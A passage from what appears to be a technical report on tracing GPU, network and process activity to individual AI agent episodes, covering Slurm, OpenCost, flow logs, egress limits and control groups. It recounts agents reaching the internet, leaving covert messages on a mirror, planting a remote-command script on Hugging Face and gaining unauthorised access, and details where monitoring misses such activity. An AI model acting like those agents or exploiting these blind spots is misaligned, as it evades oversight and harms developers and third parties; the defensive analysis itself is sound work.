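Slurm's own GPU accounting can record the number of GPUs allocated (gres/gpu), their utilisation (gres/gpuutil) and the memory used (gres/gpumem). According to SchedMD, switching on gres/gpu also switches on the other two. Slurm fills in those two only if it detects the GPUs through NVML or the equivalent AMD library. A newer method of detecting NVIDIA GPUs doesn't need NVML, so a centre that adopts it may unintentionally lose its utilisation records.

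In SchedMD's example, a job ran a stress test on two GPUs. Its average utilisation is 100 and its total is 200, meaning that each GPU ran at 100%. Its memory use is 36,266 MB on average and 72,532 MB in total. These units are easy to misread. In *Tracking GPU utilization with sacct*, Robertson (2024) asked other Slurm users how to interpret the same fields at a cancer hospital, after failing to find the units in the documentation.

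SchedMD describes the figures as high-water marks. If this means that Slurm keeps the highest utilisation it observed, a job that reached 100% once and then did nothing would look the same as one that was busy for a week. Unassigned work in a training job would not change the figure, because the training would already have reached the maximum.

Robertson also found that Slurm's code seems to use NVML's figures for individual processes. If so, Slurm adds up GPU use by the job's own processes, whereas Jobstats measures use of the whole chip and credits it all to the job that holds the chip. An overseer could compare the two figures. If the chip is busy but the job's processes aren't, something outside the job may be using the GPU. The comparison would need readings taken at the same time, because a maximum from one system and an average from the other could differ even if nothing outside the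 job is using the GPU.

Slurm can also record GPU energy and save a series of measurements during a job, though SchedMD's *acct_gather.conf* shows that it doesn't save a series by default. One option sends the measurements to an outside database every 30 seconds, unless the operator changes the interval. If a transfer fails, Slurm silently discards the data. A gap in the series therefore doesn't show that a GPU was idle, and someone has to check how many readings should have arrived.

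Jobstats keeps its full series of measurements for several months. When a job ends, it also stores a short summary in a comment field of Slurm's database. The summary lasts longer, so an investigator a year later may find nothing else. For jobs shorter than a minute, Jobstats uses Slurm's own efficiency report. Of the 17 measures Jobstats collects, 11 describe the whole machine, including disk traffic and traffic over InfiniBand, a fast network within the cluster. These 11 can't be divided between jobs that share a machine.

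Centres mostly use these records to find waste. Princeton University's *What is Jobstats?* lists automatic cancellation of jobs with 0% GPU utilisation among the platform's advantages. This makes sense for a university, since jobs that never used their GPUs took up 2.8% of all reserved GPU time on the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied. But an alarm for idle GPUs can't catch mining, because mining would raise a GPU's utilisation and keep the alarm from going off.

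### Several jobs on one GPU

Operators can also share a GPU between jobs, and the method they choose determines what they can measure. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a chip into up to seven isolated parts, each with its own SMs and memory. DCGM can measure each part separately, and Jobstats can match each one to a job, but Slurm doesn't record utilisation or memory for the parts because NVML doesn't provide utilisation figures for them.

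Even the allocation can be misleading. James (2024), in *GPU Accounting*, described a machine with eight GPUs partitioned this way. A job that requested one small part appeared in the accounts as having one GPU. Another administrator advised listing every size of part in Slurm's settings. Otherwise, the accounts may record the same number of GPU-hours for a job with a seventh of a chip as for a job with the whole chip.

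NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets several programs share a GPU without dividing it physically, and Slurm can assign each job a percentage of the GPU. In one of SchedMD's examples, a job that requests 200 of a GPU's 1,300 units gets 15% of it. Only one user at a time can have the service active on a machine, so jobs from different users take turns. The accounts record the percentage allocated to each job, so its actual use must be measured separately.

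Slurm also offers sharding, in which several jobs use the same GPU and nothing keeps their processes apart. A job allotted one of 32 shares could still use nearly the whole GPU. Princeton University warns that its method of matching GPUs to jobs doesn't suit clusters that share GPUs this way. Physical partitions are the better choice for agents' code that needs a GPU, because they limit how much of the GPU the code can use and make that use measurable.

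None of these methods helps with an inference server, where a single program holds the model's weights and generates text for many episodes at once. The driver reports only totals for the whole program.

### How cloud accounts treat shared and idle capacity

OpenCost is an open-source project that divides the cost of shared machines in Kubernetes clusters. Its published specification charges each container for the amount of a resource it requested or the amount it used, whichever is greater. For example, a container that requests four processors is charged for four if it uses one, and for five if it uses five.

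This rule is fair to other customers, because reserved capacity isn't available to them. Its drawback for oversight is that use below the reservation never affects the charge. Most of DeepSeek's sandboxes, for example, used only a small part of the processor capacity they had requested. Under OpenCost's rule, a sandbox using 5% of its reservation could increase its processor use twentyfold without changing its bill.

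OpenCost calculates idle cost by subtracting the cost of all the containers from the cost of the machines. An organisation can report idle cost separately or divide it among its teams, whether equally, in proportion to what each team consumed, or by another measure such as outgoing network traffic. Dividing it makes the teams' bills add up to the full cost of the machines, but removes the separate figure where an overseer could look for unexplained use.

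OpenCost calculates costs for containers because they are the smallest units it can reliably identify as using resources. This works for agents' sandboxes, which usually each have their own container or virtual machine. But an inference server might serve a thousand episodes from one container, and the specification gives the server a single charge for all of them.

A newer version of OpenCost also connects the cost of GPUs to the tokens a model processes, as Nadler and Meijer describe in *OpenCost 1.121.0*. It calculates two costs per million tokens. The usage-based cost covers the time the GPU spent on requests, and the allocation-based cost covers the whole reservation. In their example, these are $1 and $4, so the model was in use 25% of the time. The other $3 paid for keeping it loaded and ready.

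OpenCost takes its token counts and processing times from the inference software. A mining program on the same GPU wouldn't appear in them, so its cost would presumably go into the $3 and look like the cost of keeping the GPU ready. A power reading could expose it, because an idle GPU should draw less power than one that is computing. The new figures are also labeled with the model's name and version. A developer could perhaps use the version label for the policy version, if it updated the label every time the weights changed. Nadler and Meijer describe attribution to workloads and teams as unfinished work, and they don't mention individual requests.

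### Dividing a batch between requests

Inference servers process requests in batches to save work. To produce the next token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading serves every request in the batch. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, measured the energy of one such step for a model with 7 billion parameters. It took 2.66 joules with one request and 9.15 joules, about three and a half times as much, with 256 requests.

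No counter measures each request's share of the 9.15 joules, and the several rules for dividing the energy can give very different answers. In an invented example, two requests from different episodes, A and B, together take 10 GPU-seconds. Run alone, A would have taken 9 GPU-seconds and B would have taken 6. A has 8,000 tokens and B has 2,000.

The simplest rule divides the time in proportion to tokens. B has a fifth of the tokens, so it gets 2 GPU-seconds. Another rule assigns B only its marginal time, the time it added to the batch, which is 10 − 9 = 1 GPU-second. The same rule assigns A 10 − 6 = 4 GPU-seconds, which leaves 5 of the 10 unassigned.

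The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, solves this problem by averaging over the orders in which the requests could have joined. If B comes first, it adds 6 GPU-seconds. If it comes second, it adds 1. Its charge is the average:

$$\varphi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[\,6 + (10 - 9)\,\bigr] = 3.5$$

The same calculation for A gives 6.5, so the charges add up to 10.

| Rule | Charge to A | Charge to B | Total |
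|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Marginal cost | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10 |

The 5 GPU-seconds missing from the marginal costs are work that A and B shared, such as reading the weights. The Shapley value assigns each of them its own part, 4 for A and 1 for B, plus 2.5 for half of the shared part. This is a reasonable way to bill them, but it doesn't measure separate use, because the GPU read the weights once for both A and B.

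The rules give different results in real systems too. In *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran every possible combination of requests in groups of eight, 255 runs per group, to calculate Shapley values from measured energy. Dividing energy in proportion to tokens assigned about a quarter of each batch's energy to the wrong requests. The error was small for ordinary chat, where the requests were similar, and much larger when short and long prompts were mixed. An agent's requests can vary in length just as much, because the conversation grows with every command and its output.

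Running every combination quickly becomes impossible, since 32 requests would need more than four billion runs. Luo, Wang and colleagues therefore developed a shortcut called StepSplit. They found that the energy of each step consists of a fixed shared part, mostly for reading the weights, and a separate part for each request. The Shapley value then has a simple form:

$$\varphi_i = e_i + \sum_{k} \frac{a}{m_k}$$

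Here $e_i$ is the energy that request $i$ needs for itself, $a$ is the shared energy of one step, and $m_k$ is the number of requests in step $k$. The sum covers only the steps that included request $i$. When all the requests started together, the results were within 0.4–4.3% of the measured Shapley values, compared with 13.4–61.3% for dividing the energy by token count. In one batch, a rule modelled on commercial token prices assigned 356 joules to a request with a long prompt, when its Shapley value was 127 joules.

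On a live server, requests arrive and finish at different times, and removing one changes when the others run. StepSplit handles this by replaying the server's schedule on an ordinary processor after the run. A version that works during the run was less accurate, with errors of about 9% and 11% in two tests. The experiments covered models of up to 72 billion parameters on at most eight GPUs, so the figures may not hold for the largest training clusters.

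The method could give an episode a fair bill by adding up the charges for all of its requests, but the bill would also depend on what other episodes were doing. Luo and colleagues put the same 32 requests into a batch of 32 and then into a batch of 256. In the larger batch, the fair charge for each request fell to between 29% and 86% of what it had been. An investigator who sees an episode's bill drop may therefore learn only that the server was busier.

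Shared prompts make the difference between a bill and a record of events even clearer. When several requests begin with the same text, a server can process that text once and reuse the result. This is common in reinforcement learning, where many episodes attempt the same task. The Shapley value divides the GPU use for that text equally among all the requests that contain it. Assigning it all to the request that triggered the computation is less fair, and StepSplit's tests count it as an error. But an investigator who wants to know what the GPU was doing at a particular second needs to know which request triggered the computation.

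The Shapley value also depends on hypothetical cases, such as how much energy a batch would have used without B. Measuring this requires running the batch again, and the result depends on how the comparison is set up. A model's output can change slightly when different requests share the batch. Luo, Li and colleagues let output lengths vary in the experiments that ran every combination, whereas StepSplit keeps them fixed. The earlier method also subtracts idle power, while StepSplit includes it when the server is handling requests. Idle power accounts for 24–46% of the energy used during that time. Both ways of treating it are defensible, but they give different energy figures for the same request.

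A fair charge therefore doesn't show what an episode did. If B's 2,000 tokens had contained a plan for breaking into another machine instead of a code repair, its charge would still have been 3.5 GPU-seconds. The server's schedule log, which StepSplit needs for its calculation, is more useful to an investigator than the charge. It records which requests were in each step, so it can show which episodes were using the GPU at a given moment if the server kept an episode identifier with each request.

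## Measuring network traffic per job

Network records can show whether an agent contacted an outside address, which GPU measurements can't do, though they can suggest that a chip did unexplained work. Connecting the address in a network record to the sandbox that sent the traffic is harder, because machines along the route often replace the sandbox's address with their own.

### One connection from a sandbox to the internet

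Suppose an agent's command starts a download program, which uses the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) to connect to the outside address 203.0.113.5. The kernel has the most complete information available about this connection: the process, its control group, the destination and the time. A container uses the host machine's kernel, so a monitor on the host can record all four. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a monitor on the host can record only the packets (the small units in which networks carry data) that leave the virtual machine, and packets don't identify the process that sent them.

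The packets pass through the sandbox's virtual network interface, a software version of a network card. Linux keeps a running total of the bytes and packets on each interface. If every sandbox has its own interface, these totals measure each sandbox's traffic with little overhead, but they don't show where the traffic went. The totals disappear with the sandbox, so a collector has to read them just before the server deletes it.

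Packets leave the sandbox with its private address, say 10.10.0.2, as their source. Private addresses don't work on the internet, so a machine on the way out has to perform network address translation (NAT). It replaces the private address with its own and chooses a port number to recognise the replies. In many clusters the host does this for all its sandboxes, and the gateway does it again for all the hosts. A firewall between the host and the gateway therefore logs the host's address, while a server on the internet logs the gateway's.

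| Point on the route | What it can record | What the record identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel running the process | Process, destination, bytes, time | Process and sandbox |
| Sandbox's virtual interface | Total bytes and packets | Sandbox |
| Host, after translation | Destination, bytes, time | Host, unless it also logs translations |
| Shared mirror or web cache | The full request, including the file or page | Owner of the login or address used |
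| Cluster gateway | Destination, bytes, time, sometimes the protocol | Host or mirror |
| Outside server | The full request | Cluster |

A machine that translates addresses keeps a table of current connections, which an investigator could use to trace traffic back to the sandbox. But it usually deletes an entry soon after the connection closes, so the operator has to log the entries while they exist. The port number alone may not identify the right entry, so the log also needs the destination and an accurate time. According to *Full notes*, a set of personal notes on Google Cloud's translation service, the service can reuse a port for different destinations, which lets one address carry more connections than its roughly 64,000 ports would otherwise allow.

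The same notes describe how to give one pool of machines its own external IP address. If a developer did this for each training run, a third party's logs, such as those from a server that an agent attacked, would identify the run but not the episode.

### Flow records and sampling

A flow record summarizes one network connection, giving its endpoints, times and byte counts but not its contents. Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs* groups packets into connections by their two addresses, two port numbers and protocol. In an example from Google Cloud's *About traffic flows*, a machine at 10.10.0.2 sends 1,224 bytes to 203.0.113.5 and receives 5,342 bytes in reply. The exchange produces one record for each direction.

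The records also don't indicate which end opened the connection. An investigator looking into a reverse tunnel like ROME's would need to know this, and would have to find it out from the host or the firewall. Google samples outgoing packets before the firewall's rules apply, so some records describe connections that the firewall blocked. A record of outgoing packets therefore doesn't prove that the data left, though it could still be useful as evidence of an attempt.

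Recording every packet would take a lot of resources, so Google samples them in two stages. It first samples packets on each physical machine, at a rate customers can't change. *VPC Flow Logs* (Sachs and Raz, 2025) gives examples ranging from every packet on a quiet machine to one in 1,000 on a very busy one. Google then combines the sampled packets into records, and customers can choose what share of the records to keep. The default is all or half, depending on how the customer sets up the logs.

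Google estimates the true traffic from the sample. If it samples 5% of packets and finds five, it reports 100. The error in the packet count, at 95% confidence, is roughly

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{196\%}{\sqrt{c}}$$

where $c$ is the number of packets sampled. With 100 sampled packets, the count could be off by about 20%, and with 10,000 by about 2%. Byte counts are less accurate when packets vary in size. If the standard deviation of the sizes equals their mean, the 20% becomes 28%.

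Large transfers are therefore easy to measure. For 100 million packets, Sachs and Raz give an accuracy of at least 99% even on machines with exceptionally low sampling rates. For 10,000 packets, the accuracy is 93% on the median machine but only 46% on the machines with exceptionally low sampling rates.

Very small transfers may leave no record at all. A ten-kilobyte message fills about seven packets. If Google samples one packet in 1,000, the chance of catching at least one of them is

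$$1 - 0.999^{7} \approx 0.7\%$$

and if the customer keeps only half of the records, the chance falls to about 0.35%. A server running thousands of sandboxes may well be busy enough for a low sampling rate. For oversight, an operator would do better to record every connection on the sandbox hosts, which is feasible because each record is short, and use the provider's sampled logs as a check.

The aggregation interval is the period that one record covers. Google's default is 5 seconds, and customers can choose up to 15 minutes to save storage. A 15-minute record of 900 kilobytes could come from one quick upload or a steady flow of one kilobyte per second. The longer interval also makes it harder to match a record to a command in an episode's transcript, since an agent may run dozens of commands in 15 minutes.

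Google can add labels to its flow logs that identify the source of traffic. Google Cloud's *About VPC Flow Logs records* says these labels can include details of the Kubernetes source, and Microsoft's list of the fields in these logs includes Pod names. If each sandbox is a separate Pod, the label restores the identity that address translation removes, but if one virtual machine holds hundreds of sandboxes, they all get the same label. Customers can also switch labels off to save storage, though here the storage saved would not justify losing that information. To log traffic between two Pods on the same machine, customers have to switch on a separate setting.

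By default, Google stores these logs for 30 days. OpenAI's agents wrote their first file to Artifactory 91 days before the company connected them to the attack on Hugging Face. With a 30-day limit, the records of the first two months would have been gone by then.

### Why a shared mirror looks like one client

Address translation changes the addresses on a connection but keeps the connection intact. A package mirror ends the sandbox's connection and opens its own, and the two may not correspond one to one. If a hundred episodes request the same package, the mirror may download it once and serve the other 99 requests from storage, so the gateway logs a single download by the mirror. If the mirror already has the package, the gateway logs no download.

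Agents can also misuse a mirror without sending anything out of the cluster. When OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on Artifactory, the messages travelled only between the sandboxes and the mirror, so even complete gateway logs would not have included them.

The mirror's own request log can fill this gap, because a mirror has to read each request to answer it. The same is true of a web cache, which fetches web pages for other programs. OpenAI ran one called WebCache for workloads that needed limited internet access. The company's timeline includes a request that an agent sent through WebCache at 20:15 UTC on 26 May, asking Hugging Face to create a private dataset. The agent used the same Hugging Face user token as in an earlier request. A flow record of this traffic would have shown a connection from WebCache to Hugging Face and the number of bytes transferred.

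Request logs can also include failed requests. On 6 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through it and got an error each time, about 35 hours before agents succeeded. A gateway would have recorded none of these attempts if Artifactory rejected them before opening a connection.

Even a detailed request log needs some way to identify the episode each request came from. One option is to give each sandbox its own login that expires when the episode ends. OpenAI's workloads shared a credential, which made requests harder to trace to an episode.

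Another option is to give each sandbox its own address. This works only if nothing translates the address before the traffic reaches the mirror, and if the operator records which sandbox had which address at what time. A large operator would quickly run out of addresses and have to reuse them. Amazon's 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks would have used each address in a range of 65,536 about 47 times.

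The most direct solution is to record the episode's identifier in the request log. A small proxy on the host could add the identifier to each request before forwarding it to the mirror. The proxy should run outside the sandbox so that the agent can't alter the identifier. An investigator could then find every episode that requested a package, including the one whose request came first and caused the download.

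A proxy that only relays an encrypted connection to a website can log which episode made the connection, the site's name and the number of bytes, but not the page or the data sent. To log those, it has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again. Passwords then pass through the proxy in readable form, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

### Traffic between GPUs

Most of the traffic in a training cluster stays inside it. Sending one 61 GB copy of the weights every six minutes averages about 170 MB per second, so even a steady upload to the internet at 1 MB per second would barely change the job's total. Egress (traffic that leaves the sandbox or the cluster) therefore needs to be counted separately from traffic between GPUs.

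Ordinary connections and remote direct memory access (RDMA) need different measurement tools. In an ordinary connection, the kernel handles every packet and can count, block or copy it. GPU machines often use RDMA instead because it is faster. The kernel helps set up the RDMA connection and registers the areas of memory that the network adapter may use. The program then puts its requests directly into the adapter's queues, and the adapters at both ends copy data between the two machines' memories. Because the kernel takes no part in the copying, packet-capture programs, host firewalls and monitors attached to the kernel's network code miss the data.

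The adapter still counts the bytes and packets that pass through each of its ports. The switch at the other end of the cable keeps its own count, which is harder for someone who has taken over the machine to alter. If the two counts differ by more than a few packets, one of them is wrong.

Slurm can collect some of these counts. SchedMD describes one plug-in that reads a port on the machine's InfiniBand card and another that reads a list of network interfaces. Both report packets and megabytes in and out, but not destinations. The InfiniBand plug-in monitors port 1 unless the operator changes the setting. The other adds up the traffic on all the listed interfaces. If the list includes both the internal network and the interface that leads outside, the upload again can't be separated from internal traffic in the total. To measure egress, an operator should list only the interface that leads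 outside.

When RDMA runs over Ethernet, Google samples the outgoing packets and produces flow records for them, as it does for ordinary traffic. A developer with its own cluster could collect flow records from Ethernet switches that support them. This would show which machines exchanged data, though it is far less than fingerprinting all cluster traffic for an outside verifier.

The internal networks that connect GPUs normally have no direct route to the internet. Data could cross one to another machine without tools on either host detecting it, but it would then need an ordinary outside connection to leave the cluster. The gateway is therefore a better place to look for leaks than the network between the GPUs, although the machine that sends the data out through the gateway may not be the one it originally came from.

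### What volume can and can't reveal

Stealing a model's weights requires moving a lot of data. Copying 1 terabyte at 1 megabyte per second takes

$$t = \frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

At 1 gigabyte per second, the same copy would take under 17 minutes, so the theft could end before anyone reads the alert. A cap on outgoing bandwidth can make it take more than a week. The copy's size would also be easy to measure. A terabyte is about 700 million packets, enough to estimate the total to within about 1% even from heavily sampled flow records.

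The delay depends on the size of the model. At the same rate, sending out a 61 GB model would take about 17 hours, and compression could shorten either time. The cap has to cover the whole cluster's outgoing traffic, because if each of Amazon's 378 sandbox servers could send 1 MB per second, together they could send a terabyte in about 44 minutes.

The extra time is useful only if someone notices the transfer. Eleven and a half days passed between OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in July and the alert that led to their discovery. They weren't stealing weights, but at 1 MB per second they could have sent out 99% of a terabyte in that time. A cap should come with an alarm for any transfer that continues for hours, even at a permitted rate.

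Remote control needs hardly any bandwidth. On 11 July one of OpenAI's agents installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched a file of commands every five seconds, ran any new ones and uploaded the results. If each check used 2 kilobytes, a day's 17,280 checks would total about 35 megabytes, or 0.04% of what a cap of 1 MB per second allows. Cryptocurrency mining also needs little bandwidth, because a mining pool sends its members short descriptions of work and receives short answers, while the computing stays on the GPU. The amount of traffic is therefore a poor measure of how much GPU time the mining uses.

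In cases like these, the destination is often the best remaining clue, since a training job has no obvious reason to contact a mining pool. But the script on Hugging Face's servers fetched its commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face, which would have looked like a normal destination there. Some of OpenAI's agents also sent requests through a public HTTP testing service and a website screenshot service, so records of those requests would have listed the two services and not the sites the agents were using them to contact.

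When the destination of a job's traffic is uninformative, the timing can help. A request every five seconds for hours suggests a program checking for instructions, although much harmless software also checks for updates on a schedule. If the program kept one connection open, a 15-minute record would combine 180 checks into a single total and hide the pattern. Each check would normally appear as a separate flow if the program opened a new connection each time, because the port number would change.

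The protocol is another clue. SSH, the usual protocol for remote access, begins with a readable line that identifies it, so a firewall that inspects traffic can recognise it even on an unusual port, whereas a flow record usually gives only the transport protocol and port number. Wrapping a protocol inside another encrypted connection can hide it from the firewall, but the connection's destination and timing remain visible.

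Traffic volume matters least when a sandbox should have no outside traffic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. Someone had left internet access open in an outside evaluator's environment, although the models' instructions stated that there was none. Anthropic began its investigation after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and reviewed 141,006 runs, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. If the evaluator had kept flow records, a search for any outside address other than the model's own interface might have found the open connection much sooner, because a single record of any size would have been enough to reveal it.

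### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about egress limits

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Because model weights are large, stealing them would use an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security systems could detect and block. The company expected eventually to set limits so low that even an attacker who had taken over much of its systems would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected. Anthropic added that the work had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which had improved its ability to detect and respond to threats. An accurate list of normal traffic is useful for attribution even if the bandwidth limit never stops a theft.

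In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that bandwidth limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. At a limit of 1 MB per second, for example, copying three terabytes would take about 35 days. Anthropic didn't publish the actual limit, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's next report, notes that bandwidth limits were still among the ten security controls Anthropic listed. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

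By 31 August 2026, Anthropic had gone beyond limiting bandwidth and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It had also retired some shared internal services and required the rest to verify one another's identity before communicating. For cyber evaluations, its default is a sandbox that can connect only to the model's interface, with the access keys kept outside the sandbox. Evaluators should check this setup before every evaluation. For tests that need internet access, Anthropic plans to work out with the evaluator whether the two of them can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside the test's limits.

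OpenAI cut off all outgoing traffic from its agents' research environment on 20 July 2026, at least initially, and later removed Artifactory from it. The longer-term plan in its August report restricts research clusters to approved destinations. It bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except for a cached service that certain tasks need. The sandbox and the cluster have independent network controls, so an agent that defeats one set still has to defeat the other. The plan doesn't cap the transfer rate.

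Blocking by default also makes the records easier to interpret, because each permitted destination should have a known purpose and traffic to any other is either an error or an attempt to get out. It doesn't solve the problem of shared services, since an approved web cache can still reach many sites on behalf of many agents. OpenAI's plan allows other research workloads, case by case, to use its cache for live pages.

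In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. According to its safety roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, it has since built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by people or models. The roadmap doesn't specify whether those records will include network connections or identify individual episodes.

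## Recording which programs run

A flow record can show that a sandbox contacted an unknown address, but not which program in the sandbox made the connection. To find out, an investigator needs a record of the sandbox's processes, which are the running copies of programs.

A Linux process starts another program by copying itself to create a child process, which then replaces its contents with the new program. The kernel gives each process a numeric ID and keeps track of its parent, user and control group. When the process ends, it leaves an exit status for its parent to collect.

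A process ID alone doesn't reliably identify a program, because Linux reuses IDs and a process keeps its ID when it switches from one program to another. A reliable record also needs the start time and the program's path. User names often can't tell processes apart either. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, measured how coding agents used a Harvard University cluster where agents and people shared the same accounts. To separate them, the researchers counted a process as an agent's if it descended from a known agent program. User names wouldn't separate Amazon's agents either, since they all run as root.

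An invented tool call shows what each kind of record can contribute. At 14:00:00 an agent sends a command to build software. A shell, the program that interprets commands, starts a compiler and a background process. The compiler uses 18 seconds of processor time and finishes at 14:00:21, when the shell exits and the output goes back to the model. The background process keeps running, using a third of one processor core. It connects to an unknown address at 14:10 and runs until the sandbox closes at 14:30.

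### Four records of one command

The oldest method is process accounting, in which the kernel writes one record as each process ends. The Linux manual page *acct(5)* lists the record's fields, including the user, start time, processor time, average memory and up to 16 characters of the command's name. A newer format adds the IDs of the process and its parent. The record does not include the command's arguments, the program's path or the process's control group. If a process ran several programs in turn, only the last one's name appears.

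In the example, the records for the compiler and the shell arrive at about 14:00:21, but the background process's record doesn't arrive until 14:30. Someone investigating the connection at 14:10 would find no record of the process that made it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Per-task statistics interface* describes a related feature that sends statistics straight to a monitoring program, but it too sends them when a task exits.

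The audit log can record a process before it ends. An operator writes rules about system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, and the kernel logs each call that matches. A rule for the call that starts a program would log the shell, the compiler and the background process moments after they start. According to the Linux manual page *auditctl(8)*, rules can match on the parent process's ID, the program's full path and the user's original login ID, among other things. The login ID helps when a person logs in and then switches accounts, but an agent's processes may have no separate login to trace.

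The audit log can also lose records. The kernel puts them in a queue, which holds 64 by default, and waits for space when the queue is full. If it still can't add a record, the operator can have it discard the record silently, print a warning or halt the machine. Halting is the safest option for the log, but it would stop every sandbox on the server. The kernel counts the records it loses, but the count doesn't show which events are missing. In an example from Red Hat's *'kernel: audit: backlog limit exceeded'*, the kernel had lost 126,533,574 records even though the queue could hold 65,536.

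Control groups provide totals of resource use instead of records of individual events. The totals include any subgroups, and a monitor can read them at any moment. The totals don't show which process used the resources or what it was running.

The most flexible method is eBPF, a Linux facility that lets an operator attach small programs to events inside the kernel. The kernel checks each program before loading it to make sure it will finish and won't corrupt memory. An eBPF program can run whenever a process starts, opens a file or makes a connection, and can record the arguments, parent process and control group in one record. The operator must choose the events in advance. As with the audit log, events can go missing if the program that reads them falls behind.

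| Method | What it records | What it leaves out | When the record is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process accounting | Name, user, start, processor time and exit status of each process | Arguments, control group, connections | When the process ends |
| Audit log | System calls that match a rule, with the process and its parent | Calls that no rule covers; records that overflow the queue | Soon after the call |
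| Control-group totals | Combined processor time and memory of the group | Which process used them, and what it ran | Until someone deletes the group |
| eBPF tracing | Chosen events, with arguments, parent and control group | Events nobody chose; events that overflow the buffer | Soon after the event |

A less resource-intensive substitute is to list the running processes at intervals. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues did this five times a second on the Harvard cluster's login machines, and acknowledge that they missed short-lived processes. They argue that this shouldn't bias their results. That is reasonable for statistics about how agents behave, but an investigator could miss the one event that matters, as with GPU readings taken at intervals.

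### After the shell exits

When the shell exits, Linux assigns the background process a new parent, normally init, the first process on the system or in the container. A list of processes made at 14:10 would therefore show the background process as a child of init, with no link to the shell. The process accounting record has the same weakness, because the kernel writes the record at 14:30, when the parent is presumably already init.

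A log of process starts preserves the original link. An audit or eBPF record from 14:00:00 would show that the shell started the background process, and an investigator could work backwards to the tool call. This works only if the log has every start in between. If the shell had started a script that started the background process, and the script's record was missing, the investigator could not use the log to link the background process to the shell.

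Control groups don't depend on the chain. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation, explains that a new process joins its parent's group when it starts. The parent's exit doesn't change the process's group, so if the tool call has its own group, the background process stays in it. At 14:00:21 the group's total is 25 seconds of processor time, 18 from the compiler and 7 from the background process. By 14:30 the total is 618 seconds. A monitor that reads the total only when the shell exits would miss 96% of the processor time the command eventually used.

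The kernel also keeps a flag that shows whether a group contains a live process, and can notify a monitor when the flag changes. If the flag is still on after the shell has returned its output, a process in the group is still running. The monitor could then freeze the whole group, which would stop the background process at 14:00:21 while leaving it in memory for someone to examine.

Groups can also fail to link a program to the agent that started it. If a command asks a running service to start a program later, the new program joins the service's group, so neither its group nor its parent shows that the agent started it.

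*MemMux* (Muku, 2026) is designed to track agents' processes without control groups, which need special privileges and don't exist on macOS. It lists the running processes once a second and raises an alert when a process it has already seen under an agent no longer belongs to any agent's family of processes. In a test, it caught all 10 processes that were deliberately detached, but each stayed alive for several seconds. MemMux can't catch a process that detaches before being listed for the first time, however long the process runs afterwards.

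A leftover process may have an innocent cause. Muku also stopped three real Claude Code sessions mid-task by ending only the main process of each. Three child processes survived, holding 525 MiB of memory in total. Alerting on every leftover process could raise many false alarms in a cluster that stops many episodes early.

### Measuring each tool call

A control group for the whole sandbox can't separate one command from the next. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, propose a separate group for each command. A wrapper around the shell creates the group, moves the command into it, and records the peak memory and duration when the command ends. The agent's software doesn't need to change. The kernel can't delete a group that still contains a live process, so in the example the wrapper would fail to remove its group at 14:00:21, and that failure would reveal the background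 process.

The researchers ran 144 software tasks in containers with two models to find out how much tool calls vary. They measured processor and memory use every second and compared the measurements with the times of the tool calls. The agent's own software used a steady 185 MB of memory, approximately, while test runs and installations pushed memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for one or two seconds. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tool calls took up 28.5% of the time but contained 98.5% of the memory bursts, so a burst outside any tool call would be unusual. With GLM-4.7-Flash, a third of the bursts fell outside tool calls, so a burst there would be much weaker evidence of unusual activity.

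It is hard to predict which resources a tool will use from its name alone. Peak memory differed by a factor of 13.7 between shell calls, depending on the command. *PeakBench* (2026) describes measuring each tool's use of processors, memory, GPUs, network and disk by running it with three different inputs. This could work for a tool with one narrow purpose, but three inputs can't represent everything an agent might do with a shell.

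*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares several kinds of task and finds that the total time a request takes doesn't reflect the resources its tools use. Web searches spent most of their time waiting for remote services, while answering questions from a local collection of documents kept the processors busy throughout. Two calls that took the same time in a transcript could therefore have used very different amounts of computing, so timing can't replace measurement either.

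It isn't always possible to create a group for each call. *TideSand* (2026), which describes a system for sharing servers between sandboxes, includes for comparison a version of AgentCgroup that used one group per sandbox, because the way commands entered the container prevented it from creating the smaller groups. An operator could then subtract the sandbox's total before each call from its total afterwards. But if the agent's next command in the example were a 60-second test, the difference would include 20 seconds of processor time from the background process, and the record would wrongly attribute that time to the test.

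Zheng, Yang and colleagues studied one agent program and one set of tasks, and they tested AgentCgroup's limits on resource use by replaying recorded memory traces rather than running live agents. The wrapper covers only shell commands, so tools that the agent's software runs within its own process, such as a simple file reader, would have no group of their own.

### Recognising a program with an uninformative name

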